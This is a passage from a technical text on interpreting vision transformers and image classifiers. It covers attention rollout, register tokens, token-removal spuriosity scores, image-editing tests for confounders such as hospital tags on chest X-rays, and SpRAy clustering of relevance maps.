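Attention rollout tries to account for the mixing between layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention weights over the heads in each layer to get a matrix W, then combine it with the identity matrix I to represent the skip connection:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

Rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers. If the class token takes 40% of its information from one token, and that token took half of its information from the corner patch a layer earlier, then that path supplies 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the class token's information. For each patch, rollout adds up the contributions of all such paths to the class token.

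Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, blanked out one word at a time, and measured the change in the prediction. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between these changes and the final layer's raw attention weights was 0.29, compared with 0.71 for rollout. The gain was much smaller for a second model, which classified the sentiment of sentences. For that model, the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

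Rollout ignores the value vectors and the small networks between the attention steps, and it gives the same map for every class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, replaced the averaged weights with

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺.

Here ∇A is the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to each attention weight, and R is the relevance that a version of layer-wise relevance propagation assigns to that weight. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ⁺ means setting negative results to zero. As in rollout, the last step multiplies the matrices across layers. In the two-patch example, the gradient is 0.1 for the corner's weight and 2 for the lung's, so this method would dim the corner.

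Chefer and colleagues compared the methods by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and recording how quickly ViT-Base lost accuracy on ImageNet. The area under the accuracy curve was 24.0% for raw attention, 20.1% for rollout and 17.0% for their method (lower is better). Their method uses gradients to make the map specific to a class, but it also sets negative values to zero, which can hide a tag that counts against that class, as in Grad-CAM. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) still gives the gap between attention and relevance as the reason for using such methods.

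### Bright patches in empty background

Some attention maps have isolated bright spots in empty areas of the image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these spots to a few tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as the others. Such tokens made up 2.37% of patch tokens in the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. They tended to come from patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours, such as plain background.

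Darcet and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to test what information these tokens contained. The classifiers identified a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time for normal tokens and 22.8% for outliers. Outliers were much better for recognising the image as a whole. On a dataset of aircraft, a classifier given one randomly chosen outlier reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% when given a normal token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the entire image.

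Attention weights can mislead a reviewer who is looking for a confounder. A bright spot on the attention map over an empty corner of an X-ray suggests that the network has detected something there, such as a faint mark, but the token for that patch may contain information about the lungs.

Darcet and colleagues eliminated the outliers by training networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed about the same or rose slightly, and one register was enough to remove the visible spots. Retraining a large network takes a lot of compute, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to get a similar effect in an existing network by editing the activity of the neurons that create the outliers.

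Not every transformer has this problem. Darcet and colleagues found no such spots in the original DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and found them in only the three largest sizes of DINOv2. Whether a token counts as an outlier also depends on the threshold. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of token vectors in each model as outliers, so even a model without artefacts will have some.

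### A head that favours the corner of chest X-rays

A corner can also be bright because it contains text. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched all 144 heads of ViT-Base for one that attends to the annotations printed on X-rays. They used 200 images from a public COVID-19 collection, in which hospital labels and patient identifiers are common. The model in their main analysis had been trained on ImageNet photographs but not for diagnosis.

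On the first X-ray Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined, head 10 in layer 8 (L8H10) put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of text in the top left corner. An even spread would give each patch 0.5%, and no other head put more than 12.4% on any one patch. For each of the 200 images, they divided the head's average weight on the nine patches in the top left corner by its average weight on 36 patches in the centre, which stood for the lungs. The ratio was above 2 in 123 images, or 62%. It averaged 57.5 in those images and 0.77 in the other 77.

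The first X-ray was an extreme case. In the 123 images, the average weight on a corner patch was 0.0164, so the nine patches together received about 15% of the head's attention, but the paper applies the 34.6% figure to all 123. It also sorts the images by the head's attention rather than by whether a person found text in them. The corners of the 123 images had higher contrast. Text would produce this, but so would other markings.

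Muhumuza and Kalenzi edited the corner to test whether the head was attending to its content. Painting it a uniform grey increased attention to the lungs, but also to the corner, apparently because the grey square stood out. They then inpainted the corner, filling it with texture copied from its surroundings, which reduced attention to it in 158 of the 200 images. Average attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the 123 affected images and stayed about the same (0.99) in the others. This is good evidence that the head attends to something printed in the corner. The rise in attention to the lungs is less informative, because the weights add up to one and any weight removed from the corner has to go elsewhere.

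L8H10 also favoured the corner in 158 of 200 X-rays from a second collection, NIH ChestX-ray14. In two related models, the same search found heads that favoured the corner in 88% (DeiT-Base) and 80% (ViT-Large) of the original 200 images.

### Two explanations for the unchanged diagnoses

These measurements did not involve diagnoses, so Muhumuza and Kalenzi also switched off head L8H10 in a version of the transformer that someone else had fine-tuned to recognise chest conditions. The predicted label changed for 10 of the 200 images (5%). It changed for 4.9% of the 123 affected images and 5.2% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.340). In a second classifier, trained to detect pneumonia, only one label changed (p = 0.435). Switching off two more heads along with L8H10 in the first classifier changed 10% of the labels, again with no significant difference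 between the groups (p = 0.532).

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the text is redundantly encoded, meaning that many parts of the network carry information about it, so the classifier can still use the text when a few heads are off. They argue that the result with three heads rules out a weak signal, and that the annotation-reading circuit is "completely invisible to output-level evaluation".

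Alternatively, the classifier may not rely on the text. A head can detect text without affecting the diagnosis, just as a network can encode a patient's race without using it. Corner text would help a classifier only if it was correlated with certain diagnoses in the training data, and the study did not measure that correlation. L8H10 also attended more to the corner before any training on X-rays, so it cannot have learned this as a shortcut to a diagnosis. It may simply detect high-contrast details near the edge of an image.

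The experiment with three heads cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both predict little effect. The two extra heads may not attend to annotations at all. Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose them because their attention was relatively focused, but neither put more than about 9% of its attention on any one patch, and the paper gives no corner-to-lung ratios for them. With one head off, the comparison was between only six changed labels and four, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

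The fine-tuning results are also inconclusive. After Muhumuza and Kalenzi trained all layers of the ImageNet model on 200 X-rays, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images where it had done so before. They suggest that training reinforced the shortcut, since the share of images in which the head favoured the corner rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. But that is only two more images, and the average ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2. A simpler reading is that a short training run on 200 images changed the head little.

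A better test would be to inpaint the text and measure the change in diagnosis instead of attention. Inpainting removes the text for every head at once, so redundancy could not hide the classifier's reliance on it. A person should first record which images contain text, and the control would be to inpaint an equally large area without text. If removing the text changed the diagnoses more than the control edit did, that would show that the classifier relies on the text, and redundancy would be a good explanation for the earlier results. If both edits had the same small effect, the rival explanation would be more likely. This test is itself an output-level evaluation, so the study's results do not show that such evaluations cannot detect reliance on the text.

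Muhumuza and Kalenzi instead propose, as the definitive experiment, fine-tuning one model on X-rays with consistent annotations and another on the same number of X-rays with the annotations removed. This could show whether annotations in the training data strengthen heads like L8H10. Finding out whether the diagnosis depends on the text would still require comparing the two models' answers on edited images.

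### Focused attention and correct answers

A related belief is that a model is more trustworthy when its attention is concentrated in one place. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three openly available models that give written answers to questions about images. The models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

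Researchers measured how widely each model's attention was spread over the image and how many separate clusters it formed. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with whether the answer was correct was 0.001 for the number of clusters (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for the spread. In one example, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention formed a single tight cluster, but it wrongly answered no.

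Attention still mattered to the answers. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. Testing whether these were the most important patches would require a comparison with masking a random 30%. The detailed pattern of weights also contained some information about whether an answer was correct. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA reached an AUROC of 0.725. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier trained on one layer's internal features reached 0.956.

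These experiments measure correctness, not reliance on a confounder, and a model that reads a hospital tag can still be right about most patients. The measures also don't account for where the attention falls, so a tight cluster on the tag gets the same score as one on the lung. The results are therefore a reason not to be reassured by focused attention, but they don't measure how often an attention map would reveal a confounder. A companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), reports the same correlations from the same 3,090 questions, so it is not an independent replication.

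### Removing patches instead of reading weights

Transformers also make it easy to measure a patch's effect directly. They accept any number of tokens, so one can delete the patch's token and run the network on the rest, instead of covering the patch with replacement pixels as occlusion does. This avoids much of the missingness bias, the change in output that the replacement pixels themselves cause.

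Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, define the influence of token k as

Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ,

where ŷ is the model's confidence in the correct class and ŷ₋ₖ is its confidence without the token. A map of all 196 patches takes 197 runs: one for the complete image and one for each deletion.

A patch's influence differs from its contribution to a single head because deleting the patch also frees the attention it draws away from others. In the earlier example, the corner contributed only 0.07 to the head's output, but deleting it would give the lung all of the attention and raise the output from 0.67 to 2.

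Kang and colleagues then compare the influence of tokens inside and outside a box around the object. The Average Token Spuriosity Index (A-TSI) and the Maximum Token Spuriosity Index (M-TSI) are

A-TSI = average influence outside the box / average influence inside it,

M-TSI = highest influence outside the box / highest influence inside it.

A value above 1 means the region outside the box matters more by that measure. Suppose a box around the lungs contains 100 patches with an average influence of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.05. Outside the box, one patch contains a tag and has an influence of 0.20, and the other 95 patches have none. The outside average is 0.20/96, or about 0.002, so A-TSI is about 0.002/0.01 = 0.2, while M-TSI is 0.20/0.05 = 4. M-TSI is therefore better at exposing a small, local confounder, and Kang and colleagues also prefer it.

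The reviewer has to mark the core region but doesn't have to know what the confounder is, which is an advantage over a test that starts with a suspected tag. However, the ratios can't be used to detect a confounder inside the box, and they become unstable when the influence inside the box is close to zero. Deleting one token at a time can also miss a watermark that covers several patches, as can occlusion with small boxes.

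Kang and colleagues applied the method to the ImageNet validation set, leaving out 11,221 images in which the box covered almost the whole image. They compared three versions of ViT-Base that differed in training. One was trained with labels throughout, while DINO and MAE first learned from unlabelled images. On the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for the supervised model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. Models with the same architecture therefore used the surroundings to different degrees depending on how they were trained.

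On the 12,458 images that at least one model misclassified, M-TSI was higher for all three models, at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that spurious features contribute to errors. A-TSI supports this less strongly because it rose for DINO but fell from 0.54 to 0.51 for the supervised model and from 0.61 to 0.49 for MAE.

The method found images in which the most influential tokens covered a watermark instead of the object. But high scores often had other causes. Among correctly classified images, the supervised model's highest class averages were for space bars (4.99), hockey pucks (3.84) and ping-pong balls (3.35). These objects are tiny, so the model may need their surroundings to recognise them, and far more patches outside the box could produce a high maximum. The space bar's label also contributes to its high score, because ImageNet has a separate class for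 typewriter keyboards with nearly identical pictures.

Kang and colleagues also checked whether attention maps could replace the 197 runs by comparing M-TSI computed from attention weights with M-TSI from token removal on the correctly classified images. The correlation was 0.308 for the supervised model, 0.288 for MAE and 0.613 for DINO. With A-TSI, the correlation was 0.806 for DINO but below 0.35 for the other two. Attention maps can therefore be a reasonable substitute in one model and a poor one in another with the same architecture. DINO is also the model in which Darcet and colleagues found no artefact patches, which might help explain the difference, though neither study tested this.

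Kang and colleagues had no ground truth, so it is less clear how well the ratios detect real confounders. They compared their scores with a method that adds noise to the core region and to the rest of the image separately. Across 4,375 images, the two methods agreed on which area mattered more 59.5% to 79.5% of the time, depending on the model and the ratio. Some of this agreement would occur by chance.

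Kang and colleagues' medical example is weaker evidence. They fine-tuned the three transformers to classify breast masses in mammograms from the VinDr-Mammo collection and used the breast as the core region. In some images with high scores, the influential patches lay outside the breast, on areas such as chest fat. They present these as examples of spurious correlations, but they show only a few images and do not report how common the pattern was. They also do not identify a feature of the chest fat that correlates with the diagnosis, so it is unclear what the models were using there.

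## Editing the image to test whether a highlighted region matters

An attribution map can suggest that a classifier relies on a hospital tag but cannot prove it, because the tag's brightness on the map also depends on the attribution method and its settings. The direct test is to edit only the tag and run the classifier again. Most of the difficulty is in keeping the rest of the image unchanged.

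### The tag on the horse photographs

The copyright tag on the horse photographs is a clear example of a map followed by an edit test. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported it, and Lapuschkin and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2019. The classifier that used the tag had a separate yes-or-no detector for each of 20 classes and was not a neural network. It represented small areas of a greyscale image by their edges and textures, summarised these in a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector, and applied a linear formula to the list.

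The Fisher vector classifier's test results did not reveal the problem. Its average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of a class above other pictures, was 80.45% for horses, compared with 81.60% for a deep network. For sheep, it was 49.58%, compared with the network's 74.04%, so horses looked like one of the Fisher vector classifier's strengths.

The relevance map highlighted the tag in the lower left corner, which appears on about a fifth of the horse photographs. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, nobody had noticed these tags in almost a decade.

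The researchers then edited the tag out of a horse photograph, and the detector no longer recognised the horse. They also pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The detector had correctly rejected the original picture, but it classified the car in the edited version as a horse.

| Image | With the tag | Without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | horse | not a horse |
| Sports car | horse | not a horse |

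In these four images, the answer depends entirely on the tag. But removing the tag left the decision almost unchanged for the deep network, whose map had highlighted the horse and rider.

Bach and colleagues attribute the contrast to the deep network's ability to model the object itself. But the two classifiers also had different training data, since the Fisher vector classifier learned from PASCAL VOC 2007 and the deep network was pretrained and then fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC 2012. Deep networks can learn to use such tags. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on bird photographs in which both the background and a copyright watermark usually matched the label. The network's worst-group accuracy was 66.5%, and randomising only the watermark during training raised this to 85.8%.

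The horse edits also don't show how often the tag determined the detector's answer, because there are only a few published examples and no count. About 80% of the horse images had no tag, and for many of those the detector used the hurdles at show-jumping events. Measuring how strongly a classifier relies on a tag requires making the same edit to many images.

### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues define such a measure, the spurious score. It starts with images that do not contain the suspected signal and that the model does not already assign to the class associated with the signal. The score is the share of these images that switch to that class when the signal is added:

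spurious score = P(f(x with signal) = c, given that f(x) ≠ c),

where f(x) is the predicted class and c is the class that goes with the signal.

Suppose a reviewer has 150 X-rays without a tag, and the model classifies 30 of them as diseased. Those 30 cannot switch to "diseased", so the reviewer leaves them out and pastes a tag into the other 120. If 108 switch, the score is 108/120 = 0.90. If six switch, it is 0.05. Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 for any signal they tested, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for all signals and classes, so a model with a score of 0.5 would be neither.

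A model can have a high score and still use the core region. If it classifies a patient as diseased whenever it detects either lung disease or a tag, adding a tag will switch every untagged patient it had classified as healthy, giving a score of 1. A model that uses only the tag also scores 1. The images that the reviewer left out help to distinguish the two models, because only the one that uses the lungs can detect disease in untagged patients.

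The score also counts only label changes. A tag that raises the predicted probability of disease from 5% to 45% has a large effect, but it would not count if the threshold for labeling a patient diseased is 50%.

### Why removal and insertion can disagree

Removing a suspected confounder from an image can help show whether the classifier relies on it. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes a model whose prediction of "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time when the people in the picture were hidden. The other 37% of cases are harder to interpret. The people may not have mattered in those images, or the racket alone may have been enough once the people were hidden.

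The earlier hospital, where 475 of 500 diseased images and 25 of 500 healthy ones have a tag, shows how large this problem can be. Suppose every diseased patient's lungs show the disease, and compare four models on the same images:

| The model answers "diseased" if it finds | Tagged images that change when the tag is removed | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| a tag | 500 of 500 (100%) | 500 of 500 (1.00) |
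| lung disease or a tag | 25 of 500 (5%) | 475 of 475 (1.00) |
| lung disease and a tag | 475 of 500 (95%) | 25 of 500 (0.05) |
| lung disease | 0 of 500 (0%) | 0 of 475 (0.00) |

The earlier min(1, lung + tag) model accepts either sign, so removing the tag changes only 5% of its predictions. In the other 95%, the lungs are enough for the diagnosis. Pasting the tag into images of healthy patients reveals that the model relies on it.

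Insertion can fail too. The model that needs both signs gets a spurious score of only 0.05, below the cut-off for "normal", yet it misses every diseased patient without a tag. The score is low because most untagged patients are healthy, and adding a tag alone does not change the model's answer for them. Running both tests and reporting the results separately for diseased and healthy patients would catch all three models that use the tag.

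Several confounders can also hide one another. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial confounders, each of which usually agreed with the label. Changing one confounder rarely altered the prediction because the other seven still favored the original class. Counting changed predictions revealed no confounders in three of five training runs, but measuring the change in the margin (the gap between the scores for the two classes) revealed all eight.

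Suppose the animal and the eight confounders each add 1 to the margin in favour of "cat", for a total of 9. Reversing one confounder changes its contribution from +1 to −1 and lowers the margin to 7. The label stays the same, but the drop of 2 is easy to measure. Measuring margins does not help if the score has reached a ceiling, as in the min(1, lung + tag) model. The reviewer then has to insert the tag or remove both signs together.

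### Missingness bias

The pixels that replace a removed region can also affect the prediction, a problem called missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out half of each ImageNet photograph in random 16 × 16 pixel squares. A ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton, apparently because the network was classifying the pattern of black squares.

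The bias can make an unimportant region look important. The network misclassified a photograph of a flatworm whether Jain and colleagues removed the most important patches, the least important ones or a random selection. Across many images, its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to what remained visible.

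Maps that rely on hiding regions have the same problem. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps with eight fill colours, and the ResNet's maps agreed on the most important patches hardly more than random maps would.

A hospital tag covers much less than a quarter of an X-ray, so the bias from hiding it should usually be smaller. A reviewer can estimate this bias by covering an area of the same size that should not matter. Suppose covering the tag lowers the predicted probability of disease from 0.90 to 0.55, and covering blank background lowers it to 0.82. The patch itself accounts for roughly 0.08 of the 0.35 drop, and the tag for about 0.27. This correction is rough, since the same patch may have a different effect in another place.

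Other methods reduce the bias in the model. A vision transformer can drop the patch's token, and Jain and colleagues found that its predictions then remained stable or changed to related classes. For the ResNet, retraining on images with half the patches blacked out greatly reduced the bias. However, the retrained model may not rely on the same confounders as the one under review.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and corrects its outputs. If z is the list of class scores for a masked image, the corrected scores are

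R(z) = Wz + b,

where W and b are fitted to make the prediction on the masked image match the prediction on the original. This is much cheaper than retraining. But if masking often hides a real confounder, the correction could learn to cancel some of the confounder's genuine effect as well. It would be safer to fit it on masks that avoid the suspected region.

### Grey patches, inpainting and generated images

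Choosing what to put in place of the region involves a trade-off between simplicity and realism. A grey patch is easy to make and changes nothing outside its borders, but it can stand out, as it did in Muhumuza and Kalenzi's X-rays. Blurring avoids the patch's hard edge but can leave a pale smudge where a white tag was, and the model may respond to the smudge as it did to the tag.

Inpainting suits a tag on a plain background because it is fairly clear what should be underneath. *ASPIRE* (2023) used inpainting to search for confounders automatically, removing one object at a time from a photograph and flagging the object if the classifier then gave a wrong answer. Like other removal tests, this can miss redundant confounders. Inpainting also cannot remove scanner noise or a colour cast, because these have no borders.

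A generative editor can change much more of the picture. It takes an image and an instruction, such as "add a lung mass", and produces a new version. The result may look natural throughout, but the editor can change too little or too much.

Alavi measured the first problem by having an image generator replace the backgrounds of photographs and an automatic checker approve the results. The edits damaged the main object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14–43% of the approved edits changed the type of background. If a model's predictions stay the same after such edits, the model may not rely on the confounder, or the confounder may still be in the images.

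### RoentMod

RoentMod is a generative editor for chest X-rays. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built it by combining two existing components without further training. The first, RoentGen, is an image generator fine-tuned to produce X-rays from text descriptions. The second is an image-to-image method that lets the generator start from a real X-ray instead of from nothing. The user names a finding, and RoentMod adds it to the X-ray in a way that is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy.

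A board-certified radiologist and a radiology resident each assessed 400 edited images without seeing the instructions. They judged 745 of the 800 images realistic (93%). For six findings, the requested change appeared in 89–99% of cases. It appeared less often for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so Cooke and colleagues dropped both from the rest of the study.

They then audited four existing models for a suspected confounder, another disease that tends to occur in the same patients. For each patient with a normal X-ray, they created six versions of the X-ray, each with one added finding, and recorded how the models' predictions for the other findings changed. If a model uses the lungs to detect pneumonia, for example, adding a hernia should have little effect on its pneumonia score.

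All four models' predictions changed for findings that the editor was not supposed to have added. ElixrB, a general-purpose chest X-ray model, showed some of the largest changes, with its predictions for pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) rising by 58 to 75 percentiles. Ark+, another general-purpose model, showed the smallest effects overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles.

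Some of these changes may be correct responses to what the editor drew. An unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 35–50% of the images for most other findings and in 92% of those with added oedema. If a model predicts an enlarged heart after the editor adds a lung mass, the edited image may therefore show an enlarged heart.

Both general-purpose models also tended to report oedema regardless of what the editor had added. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as shortcut learning, but the generator might also leave a faint haze that resembles oedema. They acknowledge that edited images could contain changes too subtle for people to see. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so the 93% realism score may be too high.

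Running the normal X-rays through RoentMod with an instruction that adds no disease could separate these explanations. If the oedema predictions still rose, the editor would be at least partly responsible. The published comparison between edited images and untouched originals cannot isolate the effect of redrawing the image.

### Controls for generated edits

Alavi found that the choice of control can determine the result. An automated search compared edits of suspected confounders with minor pixel changes, and it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. When Alavi used placebo edits as the control, the search confirmed none of them but still confirmed the confounders from the first round. Alavi made this change after seeing the first results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

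*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) used a different kind of control. It trained classifiers on chest X-rays with increasing amounts of bias in the view (the direction from which the X-ray was taken), then used a generator to change the view of each test image. The more biased the training data, the more often the classifiers' predictions changed. With non-generative alterations, the rate of changed predictions stayed flat as the bias increased. Traces left by the generator could explain some changes at every level of bias, but they would not easily explain why changes became more frequent with more bias.

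The study also warns against using the same generator to correct a classifier and to test it, because the classifier could simply learn to agree with the generator. This concern applies to part of the RoentMod study, in which Cooke and colleagues added edited images to the training data of a new model and then tested it with RoentMod images. The new model relied much less on unrelated findings in that test. More convincing evidence comes from real X-rays in external collections, where the model was better at separating patients with and without a finding for five of the six findings.

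Editing only one class can also make it unclear whether the model is responding to the added feature or to traces left by the editor. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), researchers used Nano Banana, a general image editor, to add a small calcified granuloma to normal chest X-rays, but left the pneumonia images unchanged. Performance fell, most likely because the model's predictions for the edited normal images shifted. Only those images had been through the editor, so the granuloma and the editor's traces always appeared together. Editing the normal images without adding a granuloma would help separate their effects.

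Reviewers also need to check the edits. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) confines each change to a chosen region, which protects the rest of the image but allows unwanted changes inside the region. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) counts an edit as valid only if the output is usable, the requested change is present, nothing else has changed and the image has no serious structural flaws. Two readers who did not know which method had produced each image judged these points for 240 requests. They could judge only what was visible, and the study says its evaluation does not establish whether the edits are physiologically correct.

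### Removing the core feature

An edit can also remove the feature that the model is supposed to use. *PRISM* (2025), an editor for medical images, removed support devices such as tubes and pacemakers from chest X-rays. The original classifier still predicted devices in the edited images, probably because devices often occur together with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which remained. A reviewer can run this test without knowing what the confounder is. If the prediction persists, this suggests that something else in the image can support it, although an incomplete edit could have the same effect.

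### Does an edit have to look realistic?

Researchers disagree about how realistic an edit has to be. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that an audit doesn't need clinically plausible edits, because the aim is to understand the classifier, not the disease. Its method finds the parts of other images that the classifier treats as sufficient evidence of disease and inserts them into a healthy image until the prediction changes. The sports car with a copyright tag supports this view, because the result reveals what the detector was using whether or not such a picture exists.

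But a classifier can respond to an implausible image in ways it never would to one from a hospital, as the black squares show. Realism matters more when the aim is to predict how a model will perform on new patients. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) used generated images to simulate changes in scanner and recorded sex in chest X-rays and mammograms. These tests tracked the models' loss of performance on real data from different settings more closely than tests that changed only simple properties such as brightness or rotation.

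## Finding repeated patterns across thousands of maps

A reviewer can only run an edit test after noticing something suspicious, usually while looking at individual maps. Nobody can look at every map for a dataset like ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs.

A random sample of maps can easily miss a confounder. If a share q of the images contain it, the chance that none of n randomly chosen maps comes from such an image is about

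(1 − q)ⁿ.

The copyright tag appears on about a fifth of the horse photographs, so a reviewer who looked at ten of their maps would have an 11% chance of missing it. For a confounder in 2% of images, that chance is 82%, and the reviewer would need 149 maps for a 95% chance of seeing it. At that rate, checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 149,000 maps. One sighting may not be enough to recognise a pattern. Delzer and Bender point out that the other maps can look valid because their images do not contain the confounder. Picking out striking maps by hand, on the other hand, can make a rare quirk look like the model's normal behaviour.

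### Grouping similar maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to group similar maps automatically, so that a reviewer only has to look at a few from each group. The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute a map for every image of one class. The original study used layer-wise relevance propagation, but other attribution methods also work.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same size, for example by adding up the scores within each cell of a 20 × 20 grid.
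3. Measure the distance between every pair of maps, cell by cell, and link each map to its k nearest neighbours. The original study set k to the logarithm of the number of maps, which is about 7 for 1,000 maps.
4. Write the links as a matrix, the graph Laplacian, and compute its eigenvalues.
5. Use the eigenvalues to estimate how many clusters there are.
6. Assign each map to a cluster and inspect examples from each one.

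The fourth and fifth steps need some explanation. Let wᵢⱼ be 1 if maps i and j have a link and 0 if they do not, and let dᵢ be the number of links that map i has. The Laplacian is

L = D − W,

where W is the matrix of all the wᵢⱼ and D has the dᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Now give each map i an arbitrary number xᵢ. Multiplying out shows that

xᵀLx = the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all linked pairs.

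If the maps form two groups with no links between them, assigning 1 to every map in the first group and 0 to every map in the second makes the sum zero. So L has exactly one zero eigenvalue for each separate group.

Suppose three maps highlight the lungs and three highlight a hospital tag, and each map is linked to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two clusters. If one lung map is also linked to one tag map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3, called the eigengap, still indicates two clusters. As the groups overlap more, the eigengap shrinks, and the number of clusters becomes a matter of judgement.

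Lapuschkin and colleagues normalised L, which makes classes with different numbers of images comparable. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues also give each map new coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm can use to separate the groups. The results were much the same with grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 cells.

### Four ways to recognise a horse

The Fisher vector classifier stopped recognising a horse when researchers edited out the copyright tag. SpRAy grouped this classifier's relevance maps for horses into four clusters. Maps in one cluster highlighted the horse and rider, and maps in another highlighted wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of show jumping. The other two clusters both highlighted the tag, one in portrait-format photographs and the other in landscape-format ones.

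The deep network's maps of the same photographs formed a single connected group, and so did the photographs themselves. The result for the photographs shows the advantage of clustering maps instead of images. Because the tag covers very few pixels, photographs that share it can look different even when the classifier's reliance on the tag makes their maps look alike.

SpRAy also flagged the boat class, whose maps for the Fisher vector classifier were the next most clearly separated. Those maps highlighted the water, and the boats themselves often counted as evidence against "boat".

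The horse result is a useful demonstration, but Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found the tag by inspecting maps by hand. Their aeroplane finding is better evidence that SpRAy can reveal something new.

### Aeroplanes and border padding

The deep network accepts only square images, so the researchers shrank each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels, filled the rest of the square by repeating the pixels along the photograph's edge, and cropped the result slightly. For a photograph of an aeroplane in a clear sky, this padding adds bands of plain blue at the top and bottom.

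Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps from all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand and noticed no problem with the padding. SpRAy then showed unusually large gaps between the eigenvalues for the "aeroplane" class. In one small cluster, the relevance lay on the top and bottom borders of the images.

To test whether the padding mattered, they filled the borders in other ways and measured the average change in the network's aeroplane score. For photographs of aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the score. Random noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it less than cropping the photograph or using a random colour. For photographs without aeroplanes, padding with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, and bands at the top and bottom raised it more than bands at the sides.

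The result with noise alone is weak evidence because of missingness bias. The rise in the aeroplane score for photographs without aeroplanes is more convincing, since a general disturbance would not easily explain why plain borders favour one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network recognises aeroplanes partly, but not mainly, by plain, sky-coloured borders. They also warn that a camera pointed at the sky could cause many false detections, but they did not test this.

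### Ranking a thousand ImageNet classes

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes, but doing this for 1,000 would be tedious. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, replaced the comparison with a single number for each class, τ, which measures how cleanly its maps separate into clusters. They based it on Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them. If each map had only one coordinate x, the separability before normalisation would be

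Σₖ (μₖ − μ)² / Σₖ Σᵢ (xᵢ − μₖ)²,

where μₖ is the average of cluster k, μ is the overall average, and the inner sum runs over the maps in cluster k. Two tight clusters, one at 0.1 and 0.2 and the other at 0.9 and 1.0, give 0.32/0.01 = 32. Two loose ones, at 0.1 and 0.5 and at 0.6 and 1.0, give 0.125/0.16, or about 0.8. To get τ, Anders and colleagues average the separability over several ways of dividing the maps into clusters.

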